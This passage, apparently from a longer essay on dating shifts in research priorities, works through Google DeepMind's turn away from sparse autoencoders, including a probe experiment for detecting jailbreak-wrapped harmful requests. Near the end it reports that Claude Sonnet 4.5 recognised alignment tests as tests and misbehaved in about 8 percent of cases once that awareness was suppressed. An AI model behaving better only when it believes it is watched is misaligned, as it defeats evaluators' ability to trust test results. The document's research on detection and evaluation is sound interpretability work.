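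*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger dataset of 13,388 popular AI preprints from May 2023 to April 2026. Large language models, vision-language models and diffusion models all lost share even as the number of papers on them increased. The paper places all three in the "trough of disillusionment", a label that seems wrong for subjects that are still growing.

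They also found that the median topic took eight months to reach its peak share and only one month to lose half of it. The lag formula is a reason to doubt that researchers leave so fast. Even if everyone stopped starting new projects on an agenda at the same time, its published share in the example would fall from 40 percent to 36, 24 and 12 over the next three quarters, so it would take more than six months to halve. The one-month figure probably reflects chance and changes in readers' attention. Some topics had as few as 15 papers, and in any noisy series the month after a record is likely to be lower. The preprints also come from a list that readers choose by voting, and readers can lose interest much faster than researchers can finish projects.

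### When the shift also changes the lags

All of these methods can give the wrong date if the event that turns researchers away also changes how long their remaining projects take. Suppose that in quarter 0 researchers start fewer projects on the agenda and also abandon half of those under way. The published share in quarters 0 to 5 is then 40, 23, 18, 14, 11 and 10 percent. An observer who uses the old lags and looks for a sudden fall to 10 percent will find that quarter −1 fits best, which is one quarter too early. If a damaging result came out at the start of quarter 0, the observer would wrongly conclude that researchers had turned away before it.

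A shift can also seem to end later than it did. Reviewers who have become sceptical may reject papers on the agenda, and their authors may need another two quarters to publish them. Those papers then keep appearing for longer than the old lags imply. A rule that affects everyone, such as arXiv's cap on submissions, can lengthen lags without any change in what people study.

HIV researchers faced this problem in the 1990s, when new treatments began to delay AIDS. AIDS diagnoses fell partly because infected people stayed healthy for longer, so a model with the old delays would have underestimated infections. The solution, as Sun and colleagues describe it, was to replace the single lag distribution with one that depends on the date of infection. For COVID-19, Jahja and colleagues estimated delays only from infections in the previous 90 days, because reporting became much faster during 2020.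 *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* also lets reporting delays vary over time, and *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* combines varying delays with smoothing.

Research fields offer much less data for this. Estimating the new lags requires data on projects that started just before or after the shift, and many of those are still unpublished when people most want an answer. Lead-lag correlation doesn't solve the problem either, because it normally assumes a constant delay for the whole series. One check is to repeat the calculation assuming that a quarter, and then half, of the unfinished projects were abandoned. If the estimated date moves past the event that supposedly caused the shift, we can't tell from the papers which came first.

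### Other causes of a shift

Even if the date is correct, the agenda's share may have fallen because newcomers entered the field, as with ICLR's growth. Suppose established groups publish 100 papers a year for two years, 40 of them on the agenda each year. In the second year, newcomers publish another 100 papers, 5 of them on the agenda. The agenda's share falls from 40 to 22.5 percent although no group has changed direction. Calculating the share separately for established groups and newcomers reveals this.

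Names can change too. If researchers start to describe the same work as "model internals" instead of "interpretability", a keyword search will show a decline, and so may a language model given only titles and abstracts. Reading twenty papers from before the shift and twenty from after it is a quick way to check.

A comparison with something the suspected cause didn't affect is often more useful than a more precise date. Wood compared the UK with Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, and found that fatal infections began to decline in Sweden only a day or two later than in the UK. This suggests that infections could start to decline without a full lockdown, though it doesn't prove that the UK lockdown had no effect. For a research field, the comparison might be a neighbouring method that the damaging result didn't apply to. If both methods lose share in the same quarters, the result is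 probably not the main reason, unless researchers also took it as a warning about the neighbouring method.

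## Worked case: Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the winter of 2024–25 and explained why. Few alignment teams have documented a change of direction so well. It is still easy to misdate, because team members had an SAE paper at a conference in July 2025 and the team announced a very large new collection of SAEs that December.

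### What the team hoped for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses a language model's activations, the lists of numbers inside it, as a mixture of a few features, ideally each matching a concept that a person could name. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In its December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recalled hoping that SAEs could make any activation readable, which would have made much of interpretability far easier.

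Researchers could not easily tell whether SAEs were finding a model's true concepts, because nobody has a list of those concepts to compare the features with. They instead measured how accurately an SAE could rebuild the original activations from a few features. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later doubted the value of this work. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. He found the research more productive once the team began to ask what it could do with the technique.

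### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to work on detecting harmful requests, a task that other people cared about and that seemed to suit SAEs. The detector had to work even when the user added a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into answering. They compared two kinds of detector, both trained on labelled prompts. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. An SAE probe does the same with one or more SAE features.

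The DeepMind researchers expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses thousands of numbers can fit incidental patterns in the training data, such as the style of one jailbreak. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

They tested this in three steps:

1. They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added four jailbreaks to harmful requests, and wrapped some harmful-looking text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words. This gave 4,046 training prompts.
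2. They built a test set of 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that were not in the training data.
3. They trained the probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features they did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team then retrained its SAEs on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

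A further test suggested one reason. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE had lost information that mattered mainly on new prompts.

The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because the team had used SAEs to clean the data first. One SAE feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned to treat questions as harmless and done worse on new prompts.

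### Why the team moved on

Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on parallel studies. In one of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered many more tasks, using 113 datasets that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tried five ordinary kinds of probe, picked the one that did best on validation data and used it on fresh test data, as a practitioner would. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options.

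With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce or one class was rare. Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with a standard linear one for mislabelled training data and unfamiliar test prompts, and again found no advantage.

This study and the team's own experiment were not fully independent, because both used Gemma 2 9B and the team's earlier SAEs, and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with another group's SAEs. The team also cited negative results from using SAEs to make a model forget dangerous knowledge and to steer its behaviour.

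The team's broader argument was that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers should have found more tasks on which SAEs clearly beat simpler methods. Most of the successes that included a proper comparison were on narrow or contrived tasks. Because the team based its decision on these accumulated results, the date of any single paper can't be used as the date of the decision.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating puzzling model behaviour, and could imagine returning to SAE research if someone made progress on the core problems. Nanda later said that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on inside a model, but that they do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

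### Whether the test was fair

Some researchers thought the experiment couldn't support such a broad conclusion. One commenter on Smith and colleagues' post argued that a linear probe is almost by design the best tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled. The model might use a slightly different concept of harm, which an SAE could capture correctly and still score worse than the probe. The commenter suggested testing on the model's own behaviour instead, such as by predicting whether it will refuse a request.

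In the same discussion, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, said he thought most of the value of interpretability would come from cases where nobody can collect the labelled examples a probe needs. For instance, it may be hard to build a dataset that distinguishes a model giving its own best answer from one giving the answer its user wants to hear. He had used SAE features to remove a gender cue from a classifier without any data that isolated gender. He admitted that deleting certain words from the text also worked well, which made the result weaker evidence for SAEs. He also agreed that people who had hoped SAEs would give an exhaustive and accurate account of a model should change their views substantially.

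Smith and colleagues conceded that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these SAEs were a poor choice for this task, but much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. It could still justify a change in how one team spent its time, especially alongside the other negative results.

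### Checking the dates

Most of the dates below come from Nanda's page on the forum where the team posts its updates. The page shows the time of each post to the minute.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 July to 19 December 2024 | Nanda's page lists 15 posts, 13 of them with SAEs in the title |
| 1 November 2024 | An early version of the Kantamneni study is favourable to SAE probes |
| 6 February 2025 | Nanda tells fellowship applicants he is less excited about SAEs than before |
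| 23 February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues post their preprint |
| 24 February 2025 | A hiring post mentions that the team has turned away from SAE research |
| 26 March 2025 | The team announces the change and its reasons |
| 13 to 19 July 2025 | ICML, where the Kantamneni paper appears |
| 1 December 2025 | The team describes a wider pivot "over the past year" |
| 22 December 2025 | The team announces Gemma Scope 2, its new SAE collection |

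The hiring post is the most useful of these. It mentioned the decision a month before the announcement, though in a sentence that is easy to miss. Google DeepMind was recruiting for a new subteam that would use model internals to make its products safer. In an answer about how much autonomy new staff would have, the team said it had "recently de-prioritised" SAE research after some disappointing results, as an example of its willingness to change direction.

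The post went up a day after the Kantamneni preprint. If the forum's clock was on UTC, it was still 23 February in California when the post appeared. Two of the paper's authors were on the team, so they knew its damaging results well before the public did, and the one-day gap doesn't show how quickly the team changed course. ICML's deadline usually falls in late January, so a complete draft probably existed about a month before the preprint.

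Nanda probably gave his talk on 2 December 2025, a day later than the date on its page. He says in the talk that his posts about the pivot came out the day before, and one of them is dated 1 December on the forum.

### Bracketing the decision

The decision to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority must have come by 23 February 2025, because the hiring post described it in the past tense the next morning.

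The earliest possible date is harder to set. The SAE posts of December 2024 reported finished projects, so they don't prove that the team was still committed. That month Nanda also gave a workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), on how well SAEs worked and what their biggest problems were. He was clearly weighing their usefulness by then, but the talk could have come before or after the decision.

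The team's explanation gives the best lower limit on the date of the decision. On 1 November 2024, SAE probes still performed competitively with ordinary ones in the early version of the Kantamneni study. If the later, negative version helped persuade the team, the decision came after that date. This gives a 114-day interval, from 1 November to 23 February. Without the hiring post, it would be about a month longer.

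The lower limit is less secure than the upper one. The team listed its reasons in March, and could have included results it learned of after deciding. For example, Smith and colleagues cited one study of deception detectors as "very recent work", so they were still adding evidence as they wrote.

January or February 2025 is the most likely time for the decision within the interval, because in late February the team probably would not have described a November decision as recent. On 6 February, Nanda still welcomed fellowship applicants who wanted to study SAEs, although he expected to supervise a wider range of projects than in earlier rounds. He was describing only his fellows' projects, so his statement can't date the whole team's decision, but it is consistent with a change that was under way or had just happened.

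The December 2025 post is much less useful for dating. "Over the past year" could mean any time since December 2024, and it describes a larger change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems with measurable results. The post also includes arguments that can't have influenced the original decision. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025. The model had seemed perfectly aligned in tests because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. They got that direction from one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. This is a good argument for simple methods, but it came at least seven months after the team decided to leave SAEs.

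### What a partial observer would have concluded

Someone who followed only conference papers would have seen an SAE paper co-written by two of the team's members at ICML in July 2025, 140 days after the preprint. Reading the paper as a sign of commitment would date the decision months too late. It would also be a strange reading, because the paper's main finding was that SAEs didn't help.

Later papers are harder to classify. Under *Sparse Coding*, a 2025 review of AI safety research lists a paper in which Nanda and four others used *crosscoders* to study what chat training changes in a model. Crosscoders are a variant of SAEs that can find features shared by two models or unique to one. Comparing models in this way was one of the new directions the team had named in March. An observer could reasonably count the paper as old work because of its technique or as new work because of its subject.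 Nanda's page includes a replication of Anthropic's crosscoder research from October 2024, so this line of work began before the decision, even if the later project started after it.

An observer who relied only on software releases would have been the most wrong, concluding that the team's interest in SAEs had grown. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, along with related tools the team had trained to trace computation across layers. The first Gemma Scope had covered the previous generation of models in less depth.

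The finishing rule doesn't explain this release well. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, so the team must have done much of the training after the decision. The team reused ideas from its earlier research, including a training method from the December 2024 posts. It also added a penalty on features that activate too often, similar to one Smith and colleagues had described in March as a proof of concept. One of them said at the time that the team would probably have checked the idea further if it had been continuing SAE work.

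The team had given up fundamental research on SAEs but continued to produce and use them. In the Gemma Scope 2 announcement, it said that fundamental research on SAEs remained a low priority. An observer who defined the decision as "the team stops working on SAEs" would be trying to date an event that did not happen.

An observer could get the best date from one job posting and no date from others. Another 2025 post, for Google DeepMind's wider safety team, mentioned mechanistic interpretability only as an example of its alignment work, so it gave no hint of the change. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, didn't mention SAEs and planned to extend interpretability to models that reason without readable text. Their post fits the change of direction, but it came 17 months after the first hiring post, and a general advert for a large team might have left out SAEs anyway.

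Nanda's posts would have given a surprisingly good estimate of the date. From July to December 2024, his name was on a post with SAEs in the title about every 13 days. After 19 December there were none for 74 days, and the next two, in March, were about the disappointing results. The gap suggests a change around the turn of the year. But some of the earlier posts came from fellowship projects, which tend to finish in batches, so a gap of a few weeks would have been weak evidence at the time.

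### What the 2025 paper count measures

Interpretability research grew quickly in the year the team changed course. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at five major conferences in 2025, 3.7 times as many as in 2024. The conferences accepted 38 percent more papers overall, so the topic's share rose 2.7-fold.

This growth doesn't refute the team's decision. The team had judged SAEs unlikely to transform interpretability and speculated that the field was putting too much effort into them, and both could be true of a popular technique. The team was also a small part of the field. *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people worked full time on SAEs and related methods. Even if all eight people who wrote the March announcement had previously worked on nothing else, their departure would have removed at most 8% to 16% of that workforce.

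The count also doesn't measure how other researchers responded. Mechanistic interpretability includes many methods besides SAEs, so a researcher could switch from SAEs to another one and still add to the total. Papers critical of SAEs add to it as well.

The timing is also wrong. On the conferences' usual calendars, authors submitted their ICLR 2025 papers in the autumn of 2024 and their ICML papers in late January 2025, before the team had announced anything. Only the NeurIPS deadline, in May, came after the announcement, by less than two months. Because projects take time to reach publication, most of the 100 papers must come from projects that began before outsiders knew of the decision.

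SAE research continued. According to Google DeepMind's account of their methods, Anthropic's interpretability researchers were still combining features with probes and steering when they audited new Claude models in late 2025. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and found that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). A count of SAE papers would include this one, even though its result casts doubt on the method.

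### A count that could measure the response

A better measure would be the monthly number of new preprints that develop SAEs, alongside the total for interpretability, from early 2024 to at least the end of 2026. It should leave out papers by the DeepMind team. An observer would also need to follow people who had published on SAEs before November 2024, in case newcomers diluted SAEs' share of the total.

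Even with careful counting, a decline might take a long time to detect. Suppose researchers post 20 papers a month developing SAEs, and that number falls by a quarter to 15. With ordinary random variation, an observer would need about eleven months of data on each side of the change for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the number fell by a quarter from 60 papers a month, four months on each side would be enough. The months just after the announcement wouldn't count towards either period, because of the wind-down.

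The announcement is also a poor starting point for measuring the response. Researchers could read the Kantamneni preprint in February, and anyone who applied for Nanda's fellowship knew of his doubts before that. If SAE papers began to decline in the summer of 2025, their authors might have been responding to the announcement, the earlier negative results or their own failed experiments. Distinguishing these causes would require asking the authors when they chose their next projects and what they had read by then.
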